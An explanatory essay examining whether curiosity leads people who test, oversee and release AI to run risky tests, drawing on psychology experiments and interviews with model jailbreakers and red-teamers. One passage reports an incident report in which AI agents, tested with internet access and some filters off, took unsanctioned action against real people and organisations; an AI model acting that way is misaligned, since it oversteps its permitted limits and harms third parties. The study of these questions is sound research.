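# Curiosity as a cause of risky decisions in testing and releasing AI

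## The claim and the decisions it concerns

Curiosity is the desire to know something, whether or not the knowledge will be useful. Psychologists have shown that people will sometimes expose themselves to something they expect to be unpleasant because they want to find out what happens. Developers of artificial intelligence often cannot predict how their systems will behave, and the most direct way to find out is to switch a system on and watch. The question is whether the wish to see what happens leads the people who test, oversee and release these systems to switch on dangerous behaviour that they would otherwise have left off.

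Suppose a tester at an AI company is working with a new model that has shown some skill at breaking into computers. So far she has run it only in an environment with no outside connection. She expects that with internet access it would try something it shouldn't, perhaps against a stranger's computer, but she doesn't know what. She has the authority to connect it to the internet, and she does so to see what it will do.

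She could have an excellent reason. If the company is about to sell the model with internet access, and would hold it back after a bad result, it is much better for her to find the problem than for customers to find it. But suppose the company has already decided to keep the model offline, and nobody will change anything whatever the log contains. The same act would then teach her the same thing and put the stranger at the same risk, but the knowledge would have no use.

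Information is instrumental if it could change a decision and so improve the result, and non-instrumental if it can't change any decision the person faces. The same log can be instrumental for the engineer who chooses the safeguards and non-instrumental for a colleague in another department. People can be curious about both kinds. When a tester is curious about something she needs to know, her curiosity does no damage and probably makes her better at the job. The worry is about cases where she wants to know something more than she needs to. She may have trouble recognizing these cases, since almost any fact about a model might matter to some later decision. Decision theorists can measure the need as the "value of information", the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before, but a tester in a hurry is unlikely to calculate it.

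### Who decides, and about what

An overseer is a person with authority to decide what an AI system may do, what access it gets or whether to release it. The tester is an overseer while she controls the connection. The manager who approves her test and an executive who signs off on a launch are also overseers.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up a small version of the situation. They built AI agents, which are language models that can act through software tools as well as write. Each agent had an email account, lasting memory and unrestricted power to run commands on its own virtual machine, which was isolated from anybody's personal files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks with the agents, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the systems. Each agent had an "owner", the human who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions, which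 makes the owner an overseer in the narrowest sense. Shapira and colleagues argue that open-ended exploration suits the search for dangers nobody has thought of, because a single concrete failure is often enough to prove a weakness. This is a good argument, but open-ended exploration is also where a tester would find it hardest to tell whether she is following a plan or her own curiosity.

Two activities are very common in such work, and a tester can easily do both in one afternoon. Capability probing is testing whether a model can do something dangerous, often with some safeguards removed. The tester with the network connection is doing this. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to find its faults, and in particular to learn whether anyone can get past its safeguards. The name comes from war games, in which a red team plays the enemy.

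Release means giving people outside the developing team access to a model, an agent built on it, or its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run). It is usually a business decision, but it is also a kind of experiment, because a developer cannot fully learn what the public will do with a model until the public has it.

Individuals' private motives may affect these decisions. Jasmine Sun, a writer who has held long off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies, discussed their influence in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She said that very few people shape the most advanced systems, so their personal beliefs can carry a lot of weight in large decisions. If that is true of their beliefs, it is presumably also true of their curiosity.

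### Three strengths of the claim

"Curiosity makes people take risks with AI" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

- **Weak:** curiosity is among the motives of the people who test, oversee and release AI.
- **Middle:** curiosity tips close decisions. Where the reasons for and against a test or a release nearly balance, the wish to know settles the matter in favour of going ahead.
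- **Strong:** curiosity leads people to go ahead although they expect net harm, which is to say that they expect a worse outcome than if they had left the thing alone, even after counting whatever they will learn.

Testimony is enough to support the weak claim, and some exists. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The researchers approached the most active contributors to online discussions of such attacks and asked each for further names. Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, mainly out of curiosity, for fun, or out of concern about the harm the models might do. They also mentioned pay, job prospects and attention on social media. One described starting with a question like "would it do this?"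 and then losing an hour or two to something he "didn't even really mean to be trying out". Inie and colleagues mostly decline to count how many interviewees gave each motive, because their method is meant to discover motives, not measure them. The interviews therefore establish that curiosity is a motive but give only a rough idea of how common it is.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports later interviews with people who do research on red-teaming, and it lists personal interest as only one of several motives. The others include gaps in technical knowledge, the influence of employers and the wish to make models safer. The difference from the earlier interviews may be partly due to timing, since company red teams for language models barely existed when those took place.

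Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI and who left Google in 2023, made the point more broadly. "Researchers are interested in solving problems that have their curiosity," he told Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*. His examples, getting a computer to recognise things in images and to generate convincing videos, were problems of building AI rather than dangerous tests. Institutions have also stated a purpose similar to curiosity. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* found 72 projects that aimed at AI able to reason across a wide range of subjects. Their two most common stated goals were advancing knowledge and benefiting humanity.

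The weak claim is therefore about as certain as a claim about motives can be, but little follows from it. Many of the people interviewed in 2022 and 2023 had almost no reason to restrain their curiosity. One of them said of a private chatbot producing something rude that only its user sees, "who cares, right?" Following curiosity in such cases is no evidence of what someone would do when it risked serious harm.

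The middle claim is harder to support because it concerns what would have happened otherwise, and people may not know which of their reasons was decisive. Testing it requires a comparison. An experimenter could show AI staff a series of proposed tests, equally risky and equally useful to the company, and vary only whether the approver will see the result. If approvers said yes more often when they would read the log themselves than when it went straight to another team, the most likely explanation would be their own wish to know. Company records might also show whether managers more readily approve tests with surprising possible outcomes, among tests where nobody has named a decision that the result will inform. Neither of the interview studies makes such a comparison, so for AI staff the middle claim is currently a plausible guess.

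The strong claim requires that the person believed, before acting, that the harm would outweigh the gain. An investigator would ideally establish this from a written forecast, because people may misremember what they expected once an accident has happened. A tester who foresees an incident but thinks the lesson is worth the damage does not expect net harm, even if her judgment is badly wrong. Causing harm out of curiosity isn't enough either. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a self-spreading program that brought down much of the early internet, and Inie and colleagues cite an account that he wrote it "simply to see if it could be done". Whether his case fits the strong claim depends on whether he foresaw the damage, which can't be determined from his motive alone.

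Some remarks by people in AI sound like the strong claim but are weaker. At the launch of the chatbot Grok 4, Elon Musk said he had partly made his peace with the chance that advanced AI would turn out badly, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). But he had just predicted that it would most likely be good, and wanting to witness an event is different from deciding to bring it about. Sun reports a remark that is closer to the claim. An influential person in AI told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. But the remark is second-hand, the man is unnamed, he expressed an interest rather than a decision, and Sun herself considers such views niche. Researchers who told her that they saw grave risks in their own work mostly gave other reasons for doing it, saying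 that the benefits would be enormous or that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

### Other motives for the same act

An outsider who sees the tester open the connection cannot tell whether she did it out of curiosity, because several other motives would lead her to do the same thing. One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make her lose interest. If she is only curious, reading the log of someone else's identical test should satisfy her.

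Ambition differs from curiosity in that an ambitious tester wants to be the one who gets the result. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. People often quote this as a confession of curiosity. It may be one, but wanting to see a neat problem solved is hard to separate from wanting to be the person who solves it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, discusses the remark alongside the prestige of winning and the fear that a competitor will publish first. For AI researchers, those motives seem at least as likely as curiosity.

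Reading more logs would not remove a profit motive. Hinton attributed curiosity to the researchers and said that short-term profit drives the research "for the owners of the companies". Stated motives are a poor guide to actual ones. GCRI found that corporate projects seldom gave profit as a goal, but warned that they may still have it. Individuals may also misstate their motives, and because curiosity is a respectable motive to admit to, its role probably appears larger than it is.

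Rivalry would fade if the competitors stopped. In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), researchers blamed the companies' focus on racing one another for safety falling behind. Sun heard the individual version of this reasoning, "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines how this reasoning might combine with private reward. An engineer thinks that AI will probably kill everyone and that his own work hardly changes the odds, and meanwhile he has money, "cool toys" and the respect of important people. Only the toys have much to do with curiosity, so he is not an example of the strong claim, even though he expects a catastrophe and carries on.

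Thrill-seeking is the motive most easily confused with curiosity, and the interviews with early red-teamers often don't distinguish fun from curiosity. A curious person sees danger as a drawback and would choose a safe simulation over the live internet if it gave the same answer, whereas a thrill-seeker would find the simulation dull without the danger.

Another reason to run risky tests is duty. Some people have the job of finding out what a model can do before its public release, and they would fail at that job if they declined every test that might go wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives this reason in its *Incident Report* for testing models with open internet access and some safety filters off, the conditions in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 2026. Duty stops being a reason to run a test once the result can no longer affect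 what anyone does. Sometimes no motive explains the open connection. The former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Scientific American that Anthropic and Meta had connected some of their tests to the internet by accident.

People have several of these motives at once, so looking for the true one is usually hopeless. It is more useful to ask whether the person would have gone ahead without the curiosity, which is what the middle claim is about.

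### Hsee's question about scientists

The suspicion that curiosity might mislead experts as well as ordinary people goes back to Hsee and Ruan, the psychologists behind the best-known experiments. *The Pandora Effect* (2016) reported that people would expose themselves even to electric shocks for no apparent benefit, and called the finding particularly relevant to scientists, "a community with high curiosity". The paper, as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Aren't You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*, also asks why people, including scientists, want to know how to alter human genes or build new weapons of mass destruction. Hsee and Ruan add that satisfying curiosity can yield valuable knowledge.

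Christopher Hsee went a little further in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016). He said the obvious reason for such research is to benefit ourselves, for instance in health and security. He then asked whether people might also pursue it just to satisfy their curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". He had no results on geneticists or weapons designers that could answer the question.

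His wording is also milder than the strong claim, since a scientist who pays too little attention to a risk has failed to think about the harm rather than expected and accepted it. Bowen Ruan is harsher in the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, saying that curiosity can lure people to seek information "with predictably ominous consequences". The difference matters in practice because a reminder might be enough for someone who forgot to consider the danger, while someone who saw it and went ahead needs a colleague with the power to refuse.

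Hsee and Ruan ran their experiments on students, not AI staff. The shock experiment described in Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* had 54 participants, who took any shocks themselves. The tester in the example has professional training, colleagues who will read her log and a job to lose, all of which should make her more careful than a student alone in a room. But her field attracts people who like finding things out, and the harm she risks may fall on a stranger.

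## Why uncertainty makes people seek an answer or avoid it

People are rarely curious about things they have never thought of. The tester with the network connection wonders whether her model would attack a stranger's computer because she has watched it break into machines in the lab and can picture it doing the same outside. She doesn't wonder about the thousands of things it could do that nobody has thought of. Psychologists say, roughly, that she then notices she lacks an answer, feels an urge to get it, and acts, after which the answer either satisfies her or raises another question.

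The most influential account of the first two steps is *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994), which interpreted curiosity as a form of deprivation that people feel when they perceive an information gap, meaning a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Loewenstein thought earlier theories had failed to explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour and is so often disappointing to satisfy. A feeling of deprivation would account for much of this, since hungry people also act rashly and lose interest in food once they have eaten.

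The theory has a less obvious consequence, which is that learning a little about a subject should make people more curious about it. A few facts raise the amount they would like to know by more than they raise the amount they do know, so the gap widens. Only when they know a great deal does it close. Loewenstein illustrated this by asking people to name the easternmost state of the USA. Those who heard "wrong" after each of three guesses were more curious about the answer than those who made three guesses and then heard that all were wrong. (It is Alaska, some of whose islands lie across the 180th meridian.)

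### Which questions hold a person's attention

Loewenstein and Russell Golman later turned the idea into a mathematical model, which Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, extended and tested. They define an information gap as a question that a person is aware of and to which more than one answer seems possible. How good the person feels depends on their beliefs about the answer and on how much attention they pay to the question. Three things increase that attention:

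- **Importance:** how much better or worse off the person would be under one answer than under another.
- **Salience:** how strongly the circumstances bring the question to mind.
- **Surprise:** how far recent news has changed what the person believes.

Importance is different from usefulness. A football fan may care enormously who wins a match that he can't affect.

A person's desire for an answer is how well off they expect to be after learning it, minus how well off they are now. Golman and colleagues show that this difference has three parts:

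*desire for the answer = instrumental value + curiosity + motivated attention*

Decision theorists call instrumental value "the value of information." Curiosity is the gain from reducing uncertainty while attention stays the same. The model treats uncertainty as a loss, equal to the attention a question gets multiplied by its entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain the answer is. A question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit, and a question whose two answers are split 90% to 10% has about half a bit. With equal attention, a person should be about twice as curious about the even question. But attention is seldom equal, so the tester may be 90% sure that her model will work safely online and still be far more curious about that than about an even question she hardly thinks about.

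Motivated attention arises because news makes people think about its subject. They have a further reason to find out if those thoughts are pleasant, and a reason not to if they are painful. In this model curiosity can never make someone avoid an answer, so when people avoid one, it is usually because they would hate to dwell on it.

Golman and colleagues tested parts of the model in five experiments with 2,361 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one experiment, participants could win $2 by solving three picture puzzles, the last of them hard. Half the participants got two easy puzzles first, so most of those who failed the last one had lost the money through that puzzle alone. The other half got hard puzzles throughout and mostly failed more than one. After learning that they had not won, participants could click a button to see the solution to the last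 puzzle, although it could no longer earn them anything. Seeing it took ten clicks, but participants were not told this and were only prompted to click again each time. Among those who had failed the last puzzle, people who had started with easy puzzles clicked 5.7 times on average, against 4.3 for people who had started with hard ones. The share who clicked all ten times was 25% in the first group and 14% in the second.

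A second puzzle experiment varied when the researchers offered the solution, which now took five clicks to see. Of the people who had failed the puzzles, 64% made all five clicks when the offer came straight afterwards, and 38% did when it came a day later. A similar experiment by email gave a weaker result. People could do a dull three-minute task to learn their score on a test of reading facial expressions. Of those who got the offer within 15 minutes, 46% started the task, against 37% of those who got it a day later, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was clearer among people who responded within an hour.

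The finding about importance is more troubling for AI testing. If higher stakes make people more curious even when they can do nothing with the answer, a tester may be more curious about a dangerous behaviour than a harmless one partly because it is dangerous. This is an inference from puzzles worth two dollars, in which participants risked only their own time. But it goes against the assumption that curiosity will fade as the possible harm grows.

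### From a gap to an urge

When asked how curious they are, people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, therefore also looked for signs of curiosity in the brain and in what people would give up to learn an answer. They scanned the brains of 19 students at the California Institute of Technology while showing them 40 trivia questions. The students silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity and their confidence in the guess, and then saw the answer.

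Kang and colleagues found that students were most curious when they gave themselves about a 50% chance of being right, and less curious when they had no idea or were sure, as the information-gap theory predicts. Brain scans also showed more activity in the left caudate when students first read a question that made them curious. This region deep in the brain is active when people expect rewards such as money, and the researchers concluded that curious people anticipate the answer as a reward.

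Ten other students were then each given 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, and another 20 had to wait 5 to 25 seconds for each answer they wanted. Students were more likely to spend a token or wait when they were more curious about the answer. The tokens could only be exchanged for answers, so spending them shows only which answers students preferred. Waiting is better evidence that people will give something up to satisfy their curiosity, because it took the students' time. A separate group returned 11 to 16 days later. Of the answers they had first guessed wrong, they were better at recalling the ones they had been curious about. This effect on memory would give an AI company good reason to want curious testers.

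Other researchers have not consistently found that curiosity peaks when the gap in people's knowledge is medium-sized. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, call the evidence very inconsistent. People were most curious in some experiments when they felt they almost had the answer, in others when they knew about half of it, and in others when they knew very little. The use of trivia questions may partly explain this. Someone who has no idea which composer wrote an opera probably doesn't care about opera, so a large gap in knowledge often comes with a lack of interest. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, in *Quantifying Curiosity*, argue more generally that earlier research typically failed to separate several possible causes of curiosity, including surprise and uncertainty.

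Lotteries let an experimenter vary uncertainty by setting the odds, which avoids the problem that some topics are boring. In *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* (2021), van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools showed people a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, with a sum of money attached to each colour. A computer drew a marble, and the participant won or lost the sum for that colour whatever they did. One group of 34 people rated how curious they were about the result, and another 34 rated how happy they were that the lottery would take place. As uncertainty increased, happiness fell and curiosity rose steadily, for both gains and losses, with no peak at intermediate uncertainty.

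Uncertainty affected curiosity much more than happiness, although the title makes the two effects sound comparable. When uncertainty rose by one standard deviation, curiosity rose by about a third of a standard deviation and happiness fell by about a fortieth. The fall in happiness was clear only for losses. The happiness scale ran from "not happy at all" to "very happy", so even a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anybody found the uncertainty unpleasant. Another problem is that the study measured uncertainty by the variance of the payout, which grows as the odds become more even but also as the two sums move further apart. In a "more uncertain" lottery, more money therefore often depended on the marble, which in Golman's model would make people more curious even if the odds stayed the same.

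Van Lieshout and her co-authors suggest that curiosity may be a drive to escape an unpleasant state, a hypothesis they leave for later work. One of their results doesn't fit it well. Participants knew in advance whether they would see each lottery's outcome, but this made no difference to how happy or curious they were. If not knowing were painful, they should have been happier when they knew they would get the answer. The result surprised the researchers, who thought it might have arisen because they asked participants about the lottery instead of its outcome. *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom* takes a middle position, in which an unanswered question can torment and motivate people at the same time, much as an ambitious target can.

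### Wanting an answer without expecting to enjoy it

The simplest explanation of why people pay for useless answers is that they expect to enjoy them. FitzGibbon and her co-authors think this explains ordinary curiosity quite well, but not why people take risks for information or seek answers they know will upset them. They borrow an idea from research on food and drugs. Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguished "wanting" something from "liking" it, partly because some addicts try very hard to get a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. The wanting is called incentive salience, a motivational pull that can occur without any expectation of enjoyment.

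On this view, someone who notices a gap in their knowledge judges how rewarding the answer will be, based on past experience, the amount of uncertainty and whether the news is likely to be good. They also feel an urge to find out, which can be strong even when the answer seems unlikely to be rewarding. If the tester is acting on that urge, reminding her that the log will probably be dull or distressing might not help much.

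Brain scans can't easily separate wanting an answer from expecting to enjoy it. FitzGibbon and colleagues acknowledge that activity in reward regions might reflect only expected enjoyment. Kang's group had argued that students' willingness to spend tokens and time on answers favoured a real anticipated reward over incentive salience (wanting) alone. But people also spend money on things they want and no longer like, as many smokers do, so the spending doesn't settle the matter either.

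If this idea is right, the urge should be stronger when the answer is available immediately than when it will come later. FitzGibbon and colleagues cite experiments by Kruger and Evans in which people were willing to listen in on conversations about themselves even though they expected to hear something derogatory. They were more willing when they could listen immediately, and when the information was for themselves rather than for someone else. This evidence is suggestive but limited, and it hardly proves the theory, because people are also impatient for other things, such as money and chocolate.

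This prediction is separate from the result of the puzzle experiment in which a day's delay reduced clicking. In that experiment, the question was a day old, but everyone who made the clicks saw the answer right away. A tester who has just seen something odd in a log and can open the connection with one command has a fresh question and can get an immediate answer. If the laboratory results carry over to her, her curiosity is near its peak at that moment.

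A harder problem for the theory is that wanting food depends on hunger, and nobody has yet found a bodily state that plays the same role in wanting information. Uncertainty is the obvious candidate, but it also makes people expect to enjoy an answer more, so researchers can't use it to tell which of the two processes is at work.

Curiosity also differs from hunger in what happens after it is satisfied. A meal usually ends hunger for a while, but an answer can either end curiosity abruptly or lead to more of it. Golman and colleagues explain why answers so often disappoint. News briefly draws more attention to a question, but once the person gets used to a definite answer, there is nothing left to wonder about and attention falls below its starting level. Gossip that seemed irresistible is soon forgotten. But an answer may also reveal something else the person doesn't know, and FitzGibbon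 and colleagues point out that curiosity can then feed itself. The early red-teamer who started with "would it do this?" and lost an hour or two was probably in such a loop. A tester who learns that her model did scan a stranger's server will want to know what it would have done next.

### Looking up what one could have won

The best test of wanting without liking would be whether people give something up to get useless information that reliably makes them feel worse. Psychologists have come close to this by studying counterfactual curiosity, the desire to know what would have happened if one had chosen differently. For example, someone who has just bought a house may keep checking the prices of others nearby, although the only likely effect is regret.

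FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama studied curiosity with a game in which players pump up a balloon. Each pump adds points, but the balloon bursts if it passes a hidden limit, and the player then gets nothing. A player who stops in time keeps the points and can ask to see the limit, which nearly always shows that a few more pumps would have been safe. The researchers report that, across a series of such studies, players exerted physical effort, waited and paid money to find out the limit, and felt worse afterwards.

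In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with 38 students in a brain scanner. Players chose up to 12 pumps for each balloon. They had to wait up to six seconds if they wanted to see the limit. After winning, they asked to see it 52% of the time. On a scale from −10 to 10, their mood afterwards averaged −0.42 if they had looked and 0.47 if they had not.

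Seeing the limit very likely lowered players' mood, because mood fell further the more they had missed, and only when they had looked. Players chose when to look, so the difference in mood might still have had some other cause. The effect was small, less than one point on a 20-point scale, whereas winning or losing the round changed mood by about seven and a half points.

The scans resembled those from the trivia experiment. The caudate and a region of the midbrain that supplies the reward system with dopamine were more active when players chose to look than when they declined. The nucleus accumbens, another part of the reward system, did not show this difference. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found similar caudate activity when people accepted a risk of electric shocks to satisfy curiosity or hunger. These results could reflect an urge like hunger, but they could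 also mean that players expected some satisfaction from knowing.

The computer set each balloon's limit at random, so knowing one limit could not help a player guess the next. Yet players pumped more on the next balloon after learning that they had missed a lot. Lau and colleagues treat this as a response to information with no practical value. But players may also have been learning how far balloons generally stretch, which would have been useful unless the instructions had already made it plain. On average they chose about five pumps, while the average limit was about six, so pumping a little more would have been reasonable. The researchers suggest that players may have wanted to check whether their choices were sensible. Players looked more often when each pump was worth more points, which fits that explanation.

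The results also did not support a simple link between curiosity and uncertainty. A balloon that survives two pumps has many more possible limits than one that survives ten, so if curiosity rose with uncertainty, players would have been more curious after stopping early. The number of pumps made no detectable difference to their curiosity.

The game shows that people will keep choosing an experience that tends to make them feel slightly worse. Each player had more than 70 balloons, more than enough to learn how looking felt, and many kept looking. It doesn't show that they expected to feel worse overall each time, because nobody asked them to predict their mood before they chose. Players in the scanner also gave up only a few seconds to look, since they received no bonus for their points. The earlier studies, where people paid money, are stronger evidence that people will give something up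 to get an answer.

### Choosing not to know

In ordinary life, people often avoid answers. Some people giving blood decline a medical test that they could get by ticking a box, even though the result could help them decide on treatment. Investors look up the value of their shares more often when the market has risen than when it has fallen, which economists call the ostrich effect. People are also more likely to check their bank balance just after payday. Hertwig and Engel (2016) named this kind of behaviour deliberate ignorance. It is the opposite of the counterfactual curiosity in the balloon game, because here people spare their feelings by giving up information that might be useful.

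Golman and colleagues used the same test of reading facial expressions to study the effect of bad news. They gave some participants a hard version and others an easy one, then showed each person two possible scores, one of which was their own. To learn which, participants had to do the dull three-minute task without pay. Among those who had taken the easy version, 59% completed the task, compared with 44% of those who had taken the hard one. The gap was larger when participants were grouped by their possible scores, with 60% completing the task when both scores were above average and 39% when both were below.

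The prospect of bad news discouraged people, but about four in ten still did unpaid work to find out how badly they had done. Curiosity and dread seem to have opposite effects, and which is stronger varies from person to person. Some of those who gave up may also have been fed up after a hard test.

Another set of lottery experiments suggests that uncertainty and the prospect of good news affect curiosity separately. In *Curiosity or savouring* (2021), van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues found that people were more curious about gains than losses, and more curious about uncertain results than predictable ones. Uncertainty raised curiosity by about the same amount for gains and losses. When people had to wait three to six seconds to see a result they couldn't change, they chose to wait on 45% of trials. The paper also cites work in which volunteers paid to learn good news and to avoid learning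 bad news.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the balloon game, in which players asked for the limit more often after winning (52%), when learning it was likely to cause regret, than after bursting the balloon (40%). The reason may be that a player who has won learns only that a good result could have been better, whereas someone with a poor test score learns something unwelcome about themselves. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of bad news directly.

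Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein (2020) offered a broader account of how people decide what they want to know, which Golman and colleagues consider compatible with their model. Sharot and Sunstein say information has "hedonic value" when knowing it would feel good or bad, and "cognitive value" when it satisfies curiosity. Information can have both kinds of value in addition to any practical use. Under both accounts, a person may avoid an answer while being curious about it.

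Some avoidance may be simpler and have nothing to do with bad news. Konaka and Naoki (2023), in *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors*, modelled choice as a sum of expected reward and expected information, where the weight on information can be negative. When they fitted the model to a rat's choices between two options, the weight was negative because the rat kept to the option it was surer of. It is debatable whether this shows a distaste for information or just a preference for the familiar. Many people also stick with what they know, presumably including some who work in AI.

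### When people look and when they look away

The best-supported predictor of whether people seek or avoid an answer is how pleasant it is likely to be. Golman and colleagues cite Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's survey research (2017) and the studies of investors, among other work, as evidence for this pattern. Recency and high stakes also make people more likely to seek an answer, at least when they don't dread it.

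The prediction is less certain for answers people dread, because attention can lead them either to avoid an answer or to seek it. Someone may put off a medical test to avoid thinking about illness. Once a doctor has brought up their symptoms, they can't avoid thinking about it, and they may then prefer an answer to continued worry. Golman and colleagues therefore predict that people will accept worse news when a question is already on their minds, provided that the shock of an answer would add about as much attention as it would if the question were not.

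Whether people seek an answer also depends on whether they can act on it. The evidence for a preference for good news comes from experiments in which people had no control over what they won or lost. Van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues note that when people can affect their payoffs, they explore more when facing losses than when facing gains, perhaps because a threat makes them more alert. A tester who can fix a fault has more reason to look for it than an investor has to check a falling market they can't influence.

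This suggests that two overseers could respond to the same proposed test in opposite ways. A tester may find a spectacular failure the most interesting result of her year, and it could well help her career. A manager who has promised a launch date would dread the same failure and might prefer not to learn of it, as may happen when developers cut testing short. No one has measured this among AI staff. If this is right, though, the people least tempted to run a dangerous test out of curiosity will often be those who most want not to know the result, which makes them poor judges of whether the test is necessary.

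## Experiments in which people accept harm to find out

In the balloon game and the puzzle experiments, people who satisfied their curiosity lost a few seconds, had to click more or felt slightly worse. Other psychologists have tested whether people still want to find out when doing so exposes them to electric shocks, horrible noises or pictures of violence.

### Pens that might give a shock

Hsee and Ruan had 54 students wait for what the students thought was the real experiment. Ten prank pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study, lay on a table, and the students could click them to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which would give a shock, and five with green stickers, which would not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some of them had batteries. Chicago Booth Review reports that the shocks were about 60 volts, but voltage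 alone is a poor measure of how much a shock hurts.

Students with yellow pens clicked about five of their ten pens. Students with labelled pens clicked about three of ten, one green and two red. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* gives the shares as 51% and 30%.

The students who knew which pens would hurt clicked more of those than of the harmless ones, perhaps because they wanted to know what a shock felt like or found a dead pen dull. As a result, they probably received about as many shocks as the students who didn't know. If half the yellow pens were live, five clicks would have brought two or three shocks, compared with two for the students who could see the red stickers. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty makes people click more, but much weaker evidence that it makes them receive more shocks.

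Some of the extra clicking may have come from students who simply wanted to try one pen of each kind. That takes two clicks if the pens have labels. With yellow pens, half of them live, it would take 2.7 clicks on average, because the first two might turn out the same. This difference would account for about a third of the gap between the groups.

The next experiment dealt with this by giving every student ten green pens, ten red and ten yellow. Anyone who wanted to try both kinds could click one green pen and one red pen and stop. Students clicked 42% of the yellow pens and 14% of the green and red ones, or about four yellow pens and three of the other twenty.

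### Why choosing the yellow pens is telling

Suppose that clicking a green pen is worth *G* to a student, clicking a red pen is worth *R*, and a yellow pen has a probability *p* of being live. If the student cares only about what the pen does to her, a yellow pen is worth

*pR + (1 − p)G*

This is a weighted average of *R* and *G*, so it can't be higher than both. A student who dislikes shocks should like green pens best, a student who enjoys them should like red pens best, and nobody should like yellow pens best. A taste for risk doesn't change this in standard decision theory, because with only two possible results, *R* and *G* already include its effect.

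Some students must have clicked yellow pens for something other than a shock or the lack of one, because differences in taste can't fully explain yellow's lead. If half the students liked green best and half liked red best, with yellow a close second for everyone, yellow could still have had the highest average. But each student would then have clicked at least as many pens of her favourite colour as yellow ones, so the green and red clicks together would have at least equalled the yellow clicks. In fact, green and red together got about three clicks for every four on yellow.

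A green pen never gives a shock, and a yellow pen gives one with probability *p*. If a student who dislikes shocks values a harmless click at *G*, a shock at *R*, and finding out what the yellow pen does at an extra *K*, the student will prefer the yellow pen only when *K* is greater than *p(G − R)*. At even odds, finding out has to be worth more than half the difference between a harmless click and a shock. This is a crude measure of curiosity relative to the dislike of shocks.

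The formula describes a single choice, though, and the students made several. They may have preferred the yellow pens partly because the labelled ones became boring after one or two clicks. *K* might also be the value of suspense, which people enjoy in slot machines, rather than the value of knowing. Letting students unscrew the pens and look for a battery could help distinguish the two, because this would satisfy a curious student as well as clicking would, but not a student who enjoyed the suspense. The published accounts do not mention anyone offering the students this option.

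### Noises, insects and second thoughts

Hsee and Ruan then replaced the pens with 48 buttons on a screen. Buttons marked "nails" played the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard, those marked "water" played running water, and those marked with a question mark were equally likely to play either. Some people had 44 question marks and four labelled buttons, while others had the reverse. People with mostly question marks clicked about 39 buttons, compared with about 28 for people with mostly labels.

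The more buttons people clicked, the worse they felt afterwards, and those whose screens had mostly question marks were less happy than the others. The researchers assigned the screens, so the screens probably caused the difference in mood. This is better evidence of real harm than the pen experiment provided, though some of the harm may have come from the uncertainty rather than the noise.

The last experiment took place online and used covered pictures of centipedes, cockroaches and silverfish. Half the participants saw the animal's name on each cover and half saw a question mark. Again the question marks led people to uncover more pictures and to feel worse. But when participants first had to predict how they would feel about their choice, they uncovered fewer pictures and felt happier, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

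That result bears on the strong claim that people go ahead even when they expect net harm. Hsee and Ruan write that curious people will act "even if they expect negative consequences". If the participants had already expected to feel bad and accepted it, a question about their feelings should have changed very little. The question did change their behavior, so many of them had probably not thought about how they would feel. The insect experiment better fits a milder statement in the same paper, that curious people "do not always perform consequentialist cost-benefit analyses".

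The question may instead have worked as a hint. Someone who has to say how she will feel after looking at a cockroach may conclude that the researchers think she shouldn't look. People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. *Metacognition of curiosity* reports that they underestimate how strongly useless information will attract them, so a person who expects to resist may still give in.

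### Risking a shock to learn how a trick works

Clicking a prank pen delivers the answer and the shock together, so it is hard to tell which one the person wanted. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. They showed 32 people short silent videos of magic tricks. After each video, participants rated their curiosity about the solution from 1 to 7, then saw a wheel of fortune showing the odds of a gamble they could accept or decline. The chance of losing ranged from 16.7% to 83.3%. A win earned a token towards seeing the solution after the experiment, and a loss earned a token towards a longer electric shock. In other rounds the prize was food, and the participants had eaten nothing for at least two hours.

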